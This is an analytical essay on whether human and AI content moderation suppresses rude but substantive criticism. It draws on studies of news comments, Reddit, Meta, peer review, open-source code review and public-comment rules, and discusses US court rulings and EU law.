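Human review is an imperfect safeguard for doubtful comments because people disagree about rude comments, both with one another and with the software. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared judgments of ten real comments from AOL, an American news portal. The comments covered violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). The judgments came from 863 registered users, the company's professional moderators, and the AI system that had processed the comments when people posted them.

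| Judge | Share that would publish |
|---|---|
| Users | 66% of decisions |
| AI system | 7 of 10 comments |
| Professional moderators | 5 of 10 comments |

The AI system and the professionals agreed on six of the ten comments. They would have agreed on five by chance, so their kappa is only 0.2. In three of the four disagreements, the professionals blocked a comment that the AI would have let through. Users agreed with the AI on 65% of their decisions and with the professionals on 54%, though neither figure is far above chance.

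The users' reasons are the most useful finding for judging rude dissent. When they chose to leave a comment up, 38% said there was nothing toxic about it, and 35% said it was toxic but not bad enough to remove. Many people evidently distinguish rude comments from comments that should be removed, and a single toxicity score can't represent that distinction. Users voted to publish the personal attacks 70% of the time, including one that both the AI and the professionals had blocked.

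Ten comments are too few to say much about any category, and the judges weren't answering quite the same question. The AI system also sends each comment it publishes to a moderator for checking, so it can be lenient. The users saw no thread or article, and they chose to take a survey that the commenting company designed. Barnoy also warns against treating any of the judges as correct.

Human moderators also often disagree with each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) covers five years of public moderation records from 24 Reddit forums, with 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. It defines a case as disputed if at least two moderators made opposite decisions about it. About one in seven decisions involved a disputed case. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of the others, which fits the difficulty of judging intent.

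The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because a case counts as disputed only if a second moderator looks at it and acts. If one moderator removes comment 2 and nobody checks, the case counts as undisputed.

Much of the conflict was between people and bots. Many forums use AutoModerator, a tool that removes posts containing words the moderators have listed. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the post 95% of the time, and people usually restored it. One filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the word includes "tren", which the filter blocked as part of a ban on discussing transgender issues.

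Alipour and colleagues report that bots took part in 46% of disputes, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human. These figures are hard to reconcile. The first counts individual decisions and the second counts sequences of them, so they could both be true, but only if disputes among people involved roughly 14 times as many decisions each as disputes with bots. Even the lower figure makes bots a major source of wrong removals.

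In the political forums, AutoModerator deleted comments for words such as "idiot", including one by a person calling themselves an idiot, and moderators rarely restored them. Comment 2 would probably be deleted there and not restored.

The researchers also tested six language models on 24,000 of the cases, half approved and half removed. Llama 70B, the best of them, scored an average F1 of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without a dispute and 0.51 on cases where human moderators disagreed. Guessing would score about 0.5. The models matched moderators' removals more often than their approvals, so they were weaker on the decisions that keep a rude critic's comment up.

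Alipour and colleagues suggest that better models may not solve this because disputed cases are inherently harder. But they measured difficulty using only the comment's text, and gave their models the forum's rules but not the thread. Their result therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that the comment alone is often not enough to decide the case. Newer models might do better if given the thread. Disputes may also be rarer on other forums, since the ones studied had volunteered to publish their records and most were political or controversial.

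When two human moderators disagreed, the one who overruled the other had been in the job an average of 51 days longer. A site that can't afford two reviewers for every flag could send the doubtful ones to its most experienced moderators.

### Meta moves review to AI

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies for human review. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said it would deploy each system over the next few years, once it consistently did better than the existing methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, but Meta didn't list appeals over a single deleted comment among its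 examples.

Meta's early results are impressive but have little to do with rude dissent. One system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and others caught scams and fake celebrity accounts. Software can check a suspected scam against facts, such as whether a web address is real, but no comparable check can establish whether an angry comment about a traffic study is sincere.

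The change then went quickly, and by June AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios report cited by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. That headline may overstate the plan. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, based on a *Financial Times* report, describes a target for AI to do more than 90% of review for some types of content by the end of the year, which is different from replacing 90% of the staff.

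Some Meta employees think the company is moving too fast with automated moderation. Meta responds that in tests since March, its language models have made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. If the 13% is a relative reduction, the models would make about 87 errors where people made 100. The average over all kinds of content could be better even if the models make more mistakes than people on comments from rude critics, which are a small part of what Meta reviews. To settle the question, Meta would have to publish error rates for insults and count wrong removals separately from missed abuse.

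The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, cautiously welcomed the plan. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write that it could bring significant benefits if it meets its goals, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations. In an earlier paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Board asks companies to keep testing such systems on the users most at risk from their mistakes.

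The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wants firmer limits. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) sets out the group's eight demands. Companies should use automation to help human moderators, not replace them, and should disclose when they use it and audit it for bias. They should let users appeal and explain the context, and have a human moderator decide promptly. They should also assess how their decisions affect human rights and hold their contractors to the same standards. Lawmakers should neither require automated moderation nor dictate how platforms design it.

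According to leaked documents that EFF cites, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That software predates the new language models, so the figure isn't evidence about them, but it shows that a company can run a very inaccurate filter for years. EFF also acknowledges that automation can spare human moderators, many of them badly paid, from seeing disturbing material.

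The right to explain the context would help the writer of comment 2 most. She could point out that the schools were closed and that the city had not answered her. But having a human decide her appeal might not help her. On Reddit, people often restored comments that crude keyword filters had removed, but the professionals at AOL were stricter than the AI.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Algorithmic gatekeepers* reviewed more than 200 papers and found language models most promising for assisting moderators, sorting difficult cases, explaining decisions and speeding up appeals. It also warns that most platforms rely on the same few models. If one of these models misjudges a critic, the critic may get the same decision on several sites, and again on appeal if the site reuses the model without giving it new information.

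## Risks to scientific debate

Comment 2 on the traffic study contains a methodological objection along with insults. Raising methodological objections is part of scientists' work. Peer reviewers, the researchers who judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, are expected to find faults. The review form for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, has a section for weaknesses, which a conscientious reviewer fills with negative sentences.

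Scientific critics are often blunt. *Contentiousness in science* (2005), a study of critiques in two sociology journals, describes published comments that disregard the usual politeness and treat colleagues as adversaries. A filter that reacts to negative wording might delete such criticism, or lead critics to soften it so much that the authors they criticize no longer see how serious the fault is.

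### What counts as toxic in a peer review

Luo, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection*, built a test for software that looks for toxic sentences in reviews. They collected 50,108 reviews from OpenReview, a website where many AI conferences publish theirs, and drew 1,495 at random. Five undergraduates picked out suspect sentences. Three senior researchers rated the first 50, and the two who agreed best rated 300 more. The kappa for those two rose from 0.60 to 0.92 after they discussed their disagreements. The benchmark includes only sentences on which the raters agreed, 131 toxic and 182 acceptable, so the most ambiguous cases are missing.

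A sentence counted as toxic if it fell into any of four categories:

- **Emotive comments** include sarcasm, rhetorical questions, exclamation marks and words such as "silly".
- **Lack of constructive feedback** covers vague or unsupported criticism, such as "The analysis is shallow."
- **Personal attacks** are aimed at the authors and not at their work.
- **Excessive negativity** means stressing flaws without acknowledging any merits, as in "This paper has no significance."

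Reviewers rarely swear, and Perspective gave these sentences an average toxicity score of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.32. A site using the common threshold of 0.8 would pass them all. GPT-4 wrongly flagged acceptable sentences when Luo and colleagues simply asked it whether a sentence was toxic. The counts below are calculated from their summary scores, which are all they published.

| What GPT-4 received | Toxic sentences caught (of 131) | Acceptable sentences flagged (of 182) | Kappa |
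|---|---|---|---|
| A bare question | 128 | 165 | 0.06 |
| A short summary of the definition | 118 | 94 | 0.35 |
| Full definitions of the four categories | 101 | 38 | 0.56 |

A journal that asks a model to find "toxic" sentences without defining the word could end up flagging nearly every critical remark, though models newer than GPT-4 may need less guidance.

Better models would not solve the problem with the labels. One sentence labelled toxic is "Notation and definitions used in (9) are wrong and confusing." It insults nobody and identifies the formula that needs fixing. "Major baselines are missing" also counts as toxic, because the reviewer doesn't name them.

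The rule on excessive negativity is the hardest to defend. The raters judged sentences one at a time, but reviewers usually list a paper's merits in another part of the form, so a sentence from the weaknesses section will seldom mention any. One of the guideline's examples is "This paper cannot be revised so as to be suitable for our journal", a verdict that editors ask reviewers to give. Toxic sentences came disproportionately from reviews that recommended rejection. This could be because negative reviewers are ruder or because the guideline counts rejection itself as rude, and the labels are consistent with both explanations.

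The raters had one good test for emotive wording, which resembles Rossini's deletion test. If removing a word would weaken the criticism, they treated the word as assertive, not toxic. By that test, "wrong" would be acceptable in the sentence about notation. However, the raters labeled sentences toxic less often for emotive wording than for vagueness or negativity, and only five of the 131 toxic sentences contained a personal attack. A filter trained on these labels would mostly catch criticism that is unhelpful or merely negative.

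Luo and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite 35 of the toxic sentences in a friendlier tone while keeping the criticism. Human judges preferred 28 of the rewrites. They rejected one in which a complaint about "incremental" novelty became praise for "a positive aspect of the study". But they accepted others that weakened the criticism, changing "wrong" notation to notation that "could benefit from clarification and correction", and "so many errors" to "several errors". For vague criticism, Luo and colleagues recommend that software prompt the reviewer for more detail instead of rewriting the sentence.

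### The ICLR trial

ICLR had already tried this on its 2025 reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that read each new review alongside the paper and sent the reviewer suggestions an hour after the review came in. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, which it asked the reviewer to rephrase. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 drafted suggestions, three more merged, checked and formatted them, and automated tests screened the result. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and the papers' authors never saw them.

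The researchers randomly split the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. The feedback group had 22,467 reviews and the control group 22,364. The system sent suggestions on 18,946 of the eligible reviews, and found nothing to improve in most of the others.

| Outcome | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who updated their review | 9.4% | 26.6% of those who received suggestions |
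| Average words added to a review | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of the authors' reply, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Average length of the reviewer's answer, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% (difference not significant) |

Indirect evidence suggests that criticism mostly became clearer, but the main results include no measure of tone, so they can't show whether it also became softer. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Most suggestions asked for detail, and when an LLM sorted them into five categories, none concerned rudeness. Two researchers compared 100 reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. Those reviews came from people who had adopted most of the suggestions they received, so the figure is weak evidence about the typical reviewer.

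The published examples include both effects. One reviewer complained that a method had been tried on too few kinds of task, and after the feedback kept the complaint word for word and added two questions. Another objected that some theorems needed "a strong assumption". Asked to explain, this reviewer wrote a longer passage, citing earlier work and describing the assumption as "an avenue for future work". The authors learned more about the problem, but the objection had become a suggestion.

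### Whom harsh reviews harm

Much of the concern about reviewers' tone goes back to Silbiger and Stubler's *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM* (2019). They surveyed 1,106 scientists in 46 countries, and 58% said they had received at least one unprofessional review. The definition covered comments that were cruel, aimed at the author, based on personal opinion instead of evidence, or lacking in constructive criticism. Silbiger and Stubler meant to exclude frank and even harsh reviews, but under the last criterion a short, fair rejection could count as unprofessional.

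White men were as likely as others to receive such reviews but less likely to report harm. They had an estimated 40% chance of saying the reviews had not made them doubt their scientific ability at all, compared with 30% for men of colour, 23% for women and non-binary people of colour, and 20% for white women and white non-binary people. Women and non-binary people of colour were the most likely to say the reviews had greatly delayed their careers, at 20%.

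*Quantifying professionalism in peer review* points out that the sample was self-selecting. People with a bad review to report may have been more likely to respond, so the 58% is a poor estimate of how common such reviews are. The respondents also judged the effects on their own careers, and nobody checked their publications or promotions. Still, the consistent differences between groups are a good reason for editors to stop personal attacks before authors read them, though not to require praise in every critical sentence.

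### Psychology's dispute over tone

Scientists argued about similar questions in public during psychology's replication crisis, when researchers repeated well-known experiments and often failed to get the original results. Much of the criticism appeared on blogs and social media without editorial review. In September 2016, a draft column by Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, leaked online. She wrote that colleagues were leaving the field because of "methodological terrorism". The published version, *A Call to Change Science's Culture of Shaming*, uses "methodological intimidation" instead.

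Fiske's most persuasive complaint is about critics' conduct more than their wording. She wrote that some critics overwhelm researchers with demands, much as attackers crash a website by flooding it with traffic. More than one scientist told her they had received requests for a different data set every week for months. Others said that critics had written to their tenure committees. Researchers can ignore an insult, but answering repeated requests can take up a semester. Dozens of people had told Fiske about such experiences and were afraid to speak publicly.

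A tone filter would not have helped them, because a weekly request for data can be as polite as comment 4. Critics also use such requests to find errors, and Fiske accepts that scientists must share their data within reason.

Her critics replied that tone has no bearing on whether a criticism is correct. Yarkoni (2016), in *There is no "tone" problem in psychology*, imagines a stranger who shouts at a driver, "hey, asshole, your engine's on fire!" The driver may resent the stranger but still has to put out the fire. Yarkoni doesn't defend name-calling, and he thinks scientists may object to it as long as they also answer the criticism. He also rewrote Fiske's paragraph about people leaving the field, first to blame sloppy research and then to blame cruel supervisors. Both versions sound as convincing as the original, because none of them includes any measure of how often this happens.

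The statistician Andrew Gelman also argued in *what has happened down here is the winds have changed* (2016) that for each researcher whose career suffers from public criticism, there may be three careful ones who lost a job to a rival with flashy but unsound results. His post is sarcastic throughout, but it also reports Nick Brown's recalculation of two test statistics in a paper Fiske had co-written. The printed values of 5.03 and 11.14 came out as 1.8 and 3.3, and the smaller one was no longer statistically significant. According to Gelman, Fiske and her co-authors maintained that the corrections did not change the paper's conclusion. A site that deleted the post for its sarcasm would also have removed its report of these errors.

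The comparison with a burning engine is imperfect because the driver only has to turn around to see the flames, while a statistical error may take days to check. A scientist with twenty critics has to choose which ones to take seriously, and may well start with the courteous ones. Rudeness can therefore reduce the chance that anyone acts on even a correct criticism.

Fiske and Yarkoni both object to speculation about other scientists' motives, and using software to label a critic as acting in bad faith would involve such speculation.

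Original researchers could be as harsh as their critics. *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* describes personal remarks on both sides. After one group failed to replicate a study by the psychologist John Bargh, he suggested that incompetent researchers can cause such failures. When replications of his other studies also failed, a consensus formed that incompetence was not the explanation.

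Some of the hurt comes from the criticism itself, so a filter that made every critic polite would not remove it. In experiments reported in *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, participants thought less of a researcher's competence after a single failed replication. Scientists also tend to overestimate how much a failed replication will damage their reputation, according to *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*.

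In *The Tone Debate*, Derksen and Field (2022) examine how psychologists have tried to settle disputes over tone. They describe codes of conduct, appeals to virtues such as humility, and efforts by scientists to change themselves, and compare these with the ethics of Robert Boyle's 17th-century experimental science. In their analysis, ideas about good manners are tied to ideas about knowledge and social order. If so, a company that sets the threshold of a tone filter also influences who can challenge whom, whereas the remedies they list leave that decision with scientists.

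The argument flared up again in January 2018, after a *Boston Globe* article called for more respect between scientists, and it has not ended. Inzlicht (2026) was still looking back on it this July in *When Psychology Went to War With Itself*.

### Rude reviewers in open-source projects

Programmers review each other's work too, and on open-source projects they do it in public. Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f\*\*k up" Phenomenon*, read 1,545 emails about rejected changes to the Linux operating system. The abusive email quoted in the title swore at a developer, but it also named two technical faults. It called a change that had broken something "obviously crap" and told him to fix his faulty checking tool.

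Ferreira and colleagues found no particular tone in 89% of the review emails and incivility in 7%. They counted frustration as uncivil, including sentences such as "I cannot apply a patch which has been corrupted by your email client", so the 7% includes some plain criticism. In threads where people argued, 16.6% of emails were uncivil, compared with 4.4% elsewhere. This suggests that incivility is related to arguments, although Ferreira and colleagues conclude that it is not.

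The maintainers, who decide which changes go in, wrote 86 of the 112 uncivil emails, mostly in reaction to unsuitable solutions, broken conventions or poor code. The developer accepted the criticism and made the changes in 19 cases, replied with a civil discussion or a technical explanation in 27, and stopped replying or abandoned the work in 24. Deleting the 86 emails would have removed criticism that led to better code, while leaving them up may have driven contributors away. The study has no figure for how many developers gave up after a polite rejection, so it is unclear how many left because of the tone.

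Software has trouble judging the tone of technical discussion. Ferreira and colleagues tried three tools that detect positive and negative emotion in programmers' messages, and one missed 91% of the negative sentences. At a conference, the team also showed Linux contributors an email that two tools had rated negative. Half of the contributors called it civil and 30% uncivil. The recipient, who happened to be in the room, gave context the others lacked, explaining that the email came from a colleague of 20 years who was not a native English speaker.

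In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) distinguished attacks on people from attacks on code on GitHub, the main website for shared programming projects. They told a small LLM that harsh technical criticism can be acceptable, and asked it to score hostility towards people separately from hostility towards code or processes. A second model then used these and six other scores to predict which verdicts were probably wrong, so that people could check them.

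The second model sent 80 of 898 human-labelled conversations for review and caught 69% of the LLM's mistakes. It relied most on signs of rising tension, indirect criticism and harsh words about code. Hostility towards people was a weak signal, probably because the LLM already recognised open insults. The LLM's stated confidence identified only 14% of the mistakes. Confidence was a better guide in peer reviews, where GPT-4's kappa rose from 0.56 to 0.63 when Luo and colleagues counted only its most confident answers.

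Some developers want software to act on such judgements. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an agent that would monitor and regulate the sentiment of review comments. It sensibly defines toxic comments as attacks on the code's author, but a comment can be negative without attacking anyone. For example, "This function crashes on empty input" is negative, but a programmer needs to know it.

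### Posted rules on r/science

A site can also tell people what it expects before they write. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, tested this on r/science, a Reddit forum that had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. For 29 days, software posted the rules at the top of some discussions of journal articles but not others, and the moderators did not know which. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions with 18,264 comments from newcomers.

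Posting the rules raised the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average, and raised the chance that a newcomer's comment followed the rules by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5%, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. If newcomers would have posted 100 comments without the rules, moderators would have removed 47 or 48 of them. With the rules, newcomers would post 170 comments, and moderators would remove 66 and leave about 104 up. Moderators would thus have more to remove, as Matias acknowledges, but about twice as many acceptable comments would get through.

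The r/science rules banned jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice. Matias counted all removals together, so the result doesn't show whether people became more polite or just told fewer jokes. It also doesn't show whether the rules changed what people wrote or who decided to write. General appeals may be less effective. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people using an imitation social media feed, and none significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts. The r/science message may have worked because it named specific offences and warned that moderators would remove them.

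The effect on scientific debate is unclear without knowing how many newcomers had a substantive objection to the article and whether the notice encouraged or deterred them.

### The missing test

None of these studies shows an automated tone filter suppressing a correct scientific criticism. Luo and colleagues scored sentences but removed nothing, and the ICLR system only gave advice. In the psychology and Linux mailing list cases, people, not automated filters, criticised, objected and left. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) covers online communities that argue about AI. Its toxicity detector made 25 false alarms and 22 misses on posts from polarised communities, mainly where strong criticism borders on abuse, but these were errors in classifying posts, not removals. The risk to scientific debate is therefore inferred from mistakes that filters make in other settings.

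Researchers could test this directly, and more easily than in a newspaper's comment section, because in science and programming somebody often finds out later whether the critic was right. They could collect online criticisms of papers that journals later corrected or retracted, and code reviews that warned of bugs that developers later fixed. They could then compare a moderator's verdicts on each criticism and on a polite version of it, as with comments 1 and 2. Nobody would have to guess at motives, as they would when labeling comments as good or bad faith.

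The sample should also include criticisms that turned out to be wrong. If rude critics are wrong more often than polite ones, a tone filter might raise the average quality of debate while still deleting some of the most important objections.

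## Risks to policy debate

Programmers can often find out later whether a rude reviewer was right about a bug, but policy disputes seldom end so clearly, because people disagree about values as well as facts. Even a perfect traffic count can't settle whether faster buses are worth slower cars. Officials may also run the page where a comment insults them. If the city posts its traffic study on Facebook and filters out the word "idiot", the filter removes comment 2 and shields the study's authors from an objection to their work.

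### The democratic value of rudeness

Defenders of rude speech argue that anger shows how strongly people feel. A council can learn from forty furious comments how much residents mind losing a lane, which it might not learn from forty courteous ones. The people officials already listen to also tend to know the rules of politeness best. On this point, Oh and Downey (2024), in *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse*, draw on the sociologist Norbert Elias, who argued that elites set the conventions of civility and used them to justify excluding others. A lawyer can accuse the council of incompetence in words that no filter flags, but a neighbour with less practice at formal letters may not be able to.

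Intolerant comments can also be polite. Nearly half of the intolerant comments that Rossini's coders found on Brazilian news were politely worded. Oh and Downey therefore want moderators to act on intolerance and hate speech but not on incivility.

The first argument for civility is that citizens have to go on living together after they disagree. The philosopher John Rawls based a duty of civility on reciprocity, which requires people to listen to one another, be fair-minded and make reasonable accommodations to opposing views. A more practical argument is that insults drive people out of a discussion and harden the views of opponents who stay.

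Rawls's duty of civility concerns how people reason more than which words they use, so it doesn't clearly favour a tone filter. The writer of comment 4 is polite but fails the duty by ignoring two answers. The writer of comment 2 gives a reason that officials could check, and their main fault is rudeness.

Anger and reasons often appear together. In Rossini's data, comments were more likely to be uncivil when their writers explained their opinions. A filter for anger can also affect one side of a debate more than the other. Oh and Downey ran Perspective on more than 1.8 million tweets about abortion in Ireland from 2018 and more than 6 million from the United States in 2020. In both countries it gave higher toxicity scores to women and to supporters of abortion rights. It also missed many misogynistic, homophobic and transphobic tweets that relied on humour or academic-sounding language.

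In that study, software guessed each writer's gender and position on abortion, and word lists identified the incivility and intolerance, so some labels must be wrong. Supporters of abortion rights may also have sworn more than opponents. In that case Perspective measured their rudeness correctly, but a site that deleted high-scoring tweets would still have removed a larger share of their tweets.

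Some angry comments seem to convey little beyond who hates whom. For *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, Lee and Kim (2026) collected 1.85 million comments from 160 political channels in the two weeks after a US presidential debate in September 2024. People who commented on both liberal and conservative channels made up 11.5% of commenters and wrote a third of the comments, but they were no more civil than people who stayed on one side. Lee and Kim then used a language model, GPT-4.1, to identify whom repeat writers of the most toxic comments attacked. Conservative audiences tended to reward hostile attacks on the other side's leaders, while liberal audiences did not and sometimes penalised them.

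Lee and Kim call such attackers "partisan warriors" and define them as people who go to the other side's channels to attack. But they also apply the term to people who never left conservative channels, so their finding that warriors were more common in those channels is about hostile partisans in general. They selected comments by toxicity score and did not check whether the attacks included arguments.

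The evidence that incivility drives people away is mixed. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed toxic posts from people's feeds, those people spent less time there. Researchers have linked incivility to anger, closed-mindedness and polarisation, but have also found that it can raise interest in politics and mobilise people. Overall traffic also doesn't show who leaves, since a site could maintain its traffic while losing the people the insults target.

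Moderators have reason to look at the target of an insult. Residents who call the council's work idiotic are holding officials to account, however crudely, while insults between residents mostly make it unpleasant for others to take part.

### What bystanders want platforms to do

Two preregistered studies in the *American Political Science Review* tested how much moderation people want when they see toxic posts. The researchers filed their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards.

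The first study had 5,130 American participants in three experiments. The posts targeted LGBTQ people in one, billionaires in another, and the driver of a pickup truck with Christian bumper stickers in the third. The researchers randomly assigned each person a post that was unrelated to the target, critical without toxic language, uncivil, intolerant, or threatening. The threatening version included a line about punching the target in the face. Participants then chose whether the platform should leave the post alone, add a warning label, show it to fewer people, remove it, or suspend the writer. The second study did the same with 3,734 people and posts about a Democrat or a Republican.

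The table shows how much each kind of language raised the share of people who wanted the platform to take any action, compared with a critical post without toxic language.

| Version of the post | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil | +19.3 points | +21 to 22 points |
| Intolerant | +19.2 points | +21 to 22 points |
| Threatening | +41.9 points | +52 points |

Few people wanted the harshest measures. About 11% wanted the platform to remove the uncivil or the intolerant posts about LGBTQ people. Even when the post threatened the Christian driver, most people wanted the platform to do nothing, while about 8% chose removal and 6% chose suspension.

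Participants could tell the versions apart, most often labeling the uncivil post "uncivil" and the intolerant one "intolerant". But overall they wanted action against both about equally often. Scholars such as Papacharissi and Rossini regard intolerance as the greater danger to democracy, but only in the experiment with LGBTQ targets did participants clearly want action more often against the intolerant post. When the targets were billionaires, they wanted action more often against the uncivil post.

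Support for moderation depended heavily on the target. Across all the attacks, 58.2% of participants wanted some action when the post was about LGBTQ people, 36% when it was about the Christian driver and 21.4% when it was about a billionaire. People may have good reasons for this, since some groups face more violence than others. But a classifier trained on these judgements would learn whom to protect as well as which words are rude. Party mattered less than one might expect. In the second study, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to want moderation, and they were also somewhat more likely to want it when the victim was a Republican.

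The participants came from an online recruitment service, and Democrats were overrepresented, so a politically balanced group would probably have wanted even less moderation. The participants were also bystanders, and the targets of such posts might answer differently. The researchers did not vary whether a post made a good point, so the studies can't show whether readers forgive an insult that comes with an argument.

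### When the government is the moderator

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what officials can do about rude comments. *A School Board Tried to Make Public Comments Civil* (Walsh, 2024) describes school boards across the country facing speakers angry about pandemic rules, gender policies, library books and teaching about race. Officials have similar trouble online, and courts have ruled against them in both settings.

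The online case concerned the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research. NIH allowed comments on its Facebook and Instagram posts but banned "off-topic" ones. It lacked the staff to read everything, so it used filters to hide every comment containing a listed word. The Facebook list included "animal", "mouse", "cruel" and "torture", and the Instagram list included "stop", "testing" and "hurt". Madeline Krasno, an animal rights advocate, wrote under a picture of an infected cell that it was time for an open conversation about the animal testing NIH funds. The filter hid her comment, although she had insulted nobody.

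In *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak* (2024), the D.C. Circuit treated NIH's comment threads as a limited public forum, a space that the government opens for particular subjects. Officials may restrict speech there if the restriction doesn't favour a viewpoint and is reasonable given the forum's purpose. The court found NIH's filter unreasonable. NIH often posted about animal research, and the filter would have hidden "animal testing on zebrafish is cruel" beneath its photograph of an anaesthetised zebrafish. NIH had never defined "off-topic" and did not usually tell people that it had hidden their comments, and nobody reviewed them. The judges contrasted this with library internet filters, which the Supreme Court had accepted partly because a patron could ask a librarian to unblock a page.

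The court ordered judgment for the advocates. It noted that words such as "cruel" skewed the filter against NIH's critics, but did not decide whether the keyword list amounted to viewpoint discrimination. Nobody had challenged NIH's separate ban on abusive language, so the ruling doesn't settle whether an agency may use a toxicity classifier. Still, a classifier that ignores the thread and gives the writer no notice or appeal would share most of the faults the judges found in the list.

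The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Barron v. Kolenda* (2023) concerned a rule in the town of Southborough that required remarks at public meetings to be "respectful and courteous, free of rude, personal or slanderous remarks". In 2018 Louise Barron, a resident, criticised the town's spending and its breaches of the open meeting law, which the state's attorney general had confirmed. Daniel Kolenda, who was chairing, accused her of slander and moved to end the comment session. She called him "a Hitler". According to her complaint, he then shouted that she was disgusting and threatened to have her escorted out.

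The court relied on the state constitution, which protects the right to assemble "in an orderly and peaceable manner" and seek redress from officials. The judges reasoned that orderly does not mean courteous, and that the American revolutionaries who inspired the right had been rude to the king. They also applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a restriction on speech, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrow rule. The code met neither requirement. The court declared it unconstitutional and let Barron's civil rights claim against Kolenda go ahead. Towns may still set time limits and remove people who disrupt other speakers.

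A footnote in the ruling is relevant to comments 2 and 3. The court considered a courtesy rule for criticism of officials to be viewpoint discrimination because it allows praise and forbids harsh criticism. A courtesy rule for residents arguing with each other about a tax would restrict both sides alike, so the judges did not see it as favouring a viewpoint. They would still have struck it down in a public comment session because it depends on what people say.

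The Eleventh Circuit's *Moms for Liberty* (2024) concerned the school board of Brevard County, Florida, whose chair could interrupt speech that was "abusive", "personally directed" or "obscene". The board had not defined any of these words. The chair said that "abusive" covered yelling, swearing and names that people generally find unacceptable. She interrupted one man for referring to an "evil LGBTQ agenda" and another speaker for saying "liberal left". She also stopped a woman who was repeating insults that protesters had directed at her.

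The judges applied the limited-forum test and struck down the rule on abusive speech. They quoted an earlier Supreme Court opinion that "giving offense is a viewpoint", and reasoned that a ban on offence lets people say pleasant things about a subject but not harsh ones. They found the ban on personally directed speech unreasonable because the chair enforced it haphazardly, and because parents can hardly explain a problem with a maths teacher without mentioning the teacher. They also ruled that the board could not use its obscenity rule to stop a mother reading aloud from a book held in her child's school library.

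The court left room for narrower rules, such as a ban on features of speech unrelated to viewpoint, or an explicit, narrow definition of "abusive". One judge, dissenting in part, would have upheld the current rule on personally directed remarks and stressed how hard it is to enforce any of these rules during a heated meeting.

According to the Deccan Herald's *Residents' right to be rude upheld by Massachusetts Supreme Court*, some observers fear that these rulings will lead fewer people to volunteer for town boards and lead towns to hold fewer comment sessions, which the law does not require. A town that stops holding them avoids disputes over whom it silenced, but leaves its critics worse off.

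Officials also have lawful ways to deal with a polite time-waster. Brevard gave every speaker three minutes, and a city could likewise limit how often each person may post in a thread. Such a limit would restrict the writer of comment 4 without anyone guessing her motives. It would also restrict the retired traffic engineer, but she could still use her posts to ask for an October count and call the officials clowns.

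### What private platforms owe their users

None of these rulings binds a newspaper or a social network, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. A private site may ban every insult, and the Constitution protects its choices about what to publish. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, shields sites from most lawsuits over what their users post and lets them moderate. Americans whose comments Facebook deletes can therefore appeal to Facebook, but seldom to a court.

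The European Union leaves platforms largely free to choose their own rules on manners but regulates how they apply them. Its Digital Services Act has covered platforms of all sizes since February 2024, with lighter duties for small ones. The main duties that affect a rude critic are these:

- Platforms must explain their rules and any automated moderation in clear language. They must apply the rules objectively and proportionately, with regard for freedom of expression.
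- A platform that removes or demotes a post must give the writer a statement of reasons. It has to include the facts and the rule behind the decision, whether the platform used automation, and how to challenge the decision.
- Users have at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so the platform can't leave it entirely to software.
- Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision does not bind the platform.
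- Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they pose to civic discourse and freedom of expression.

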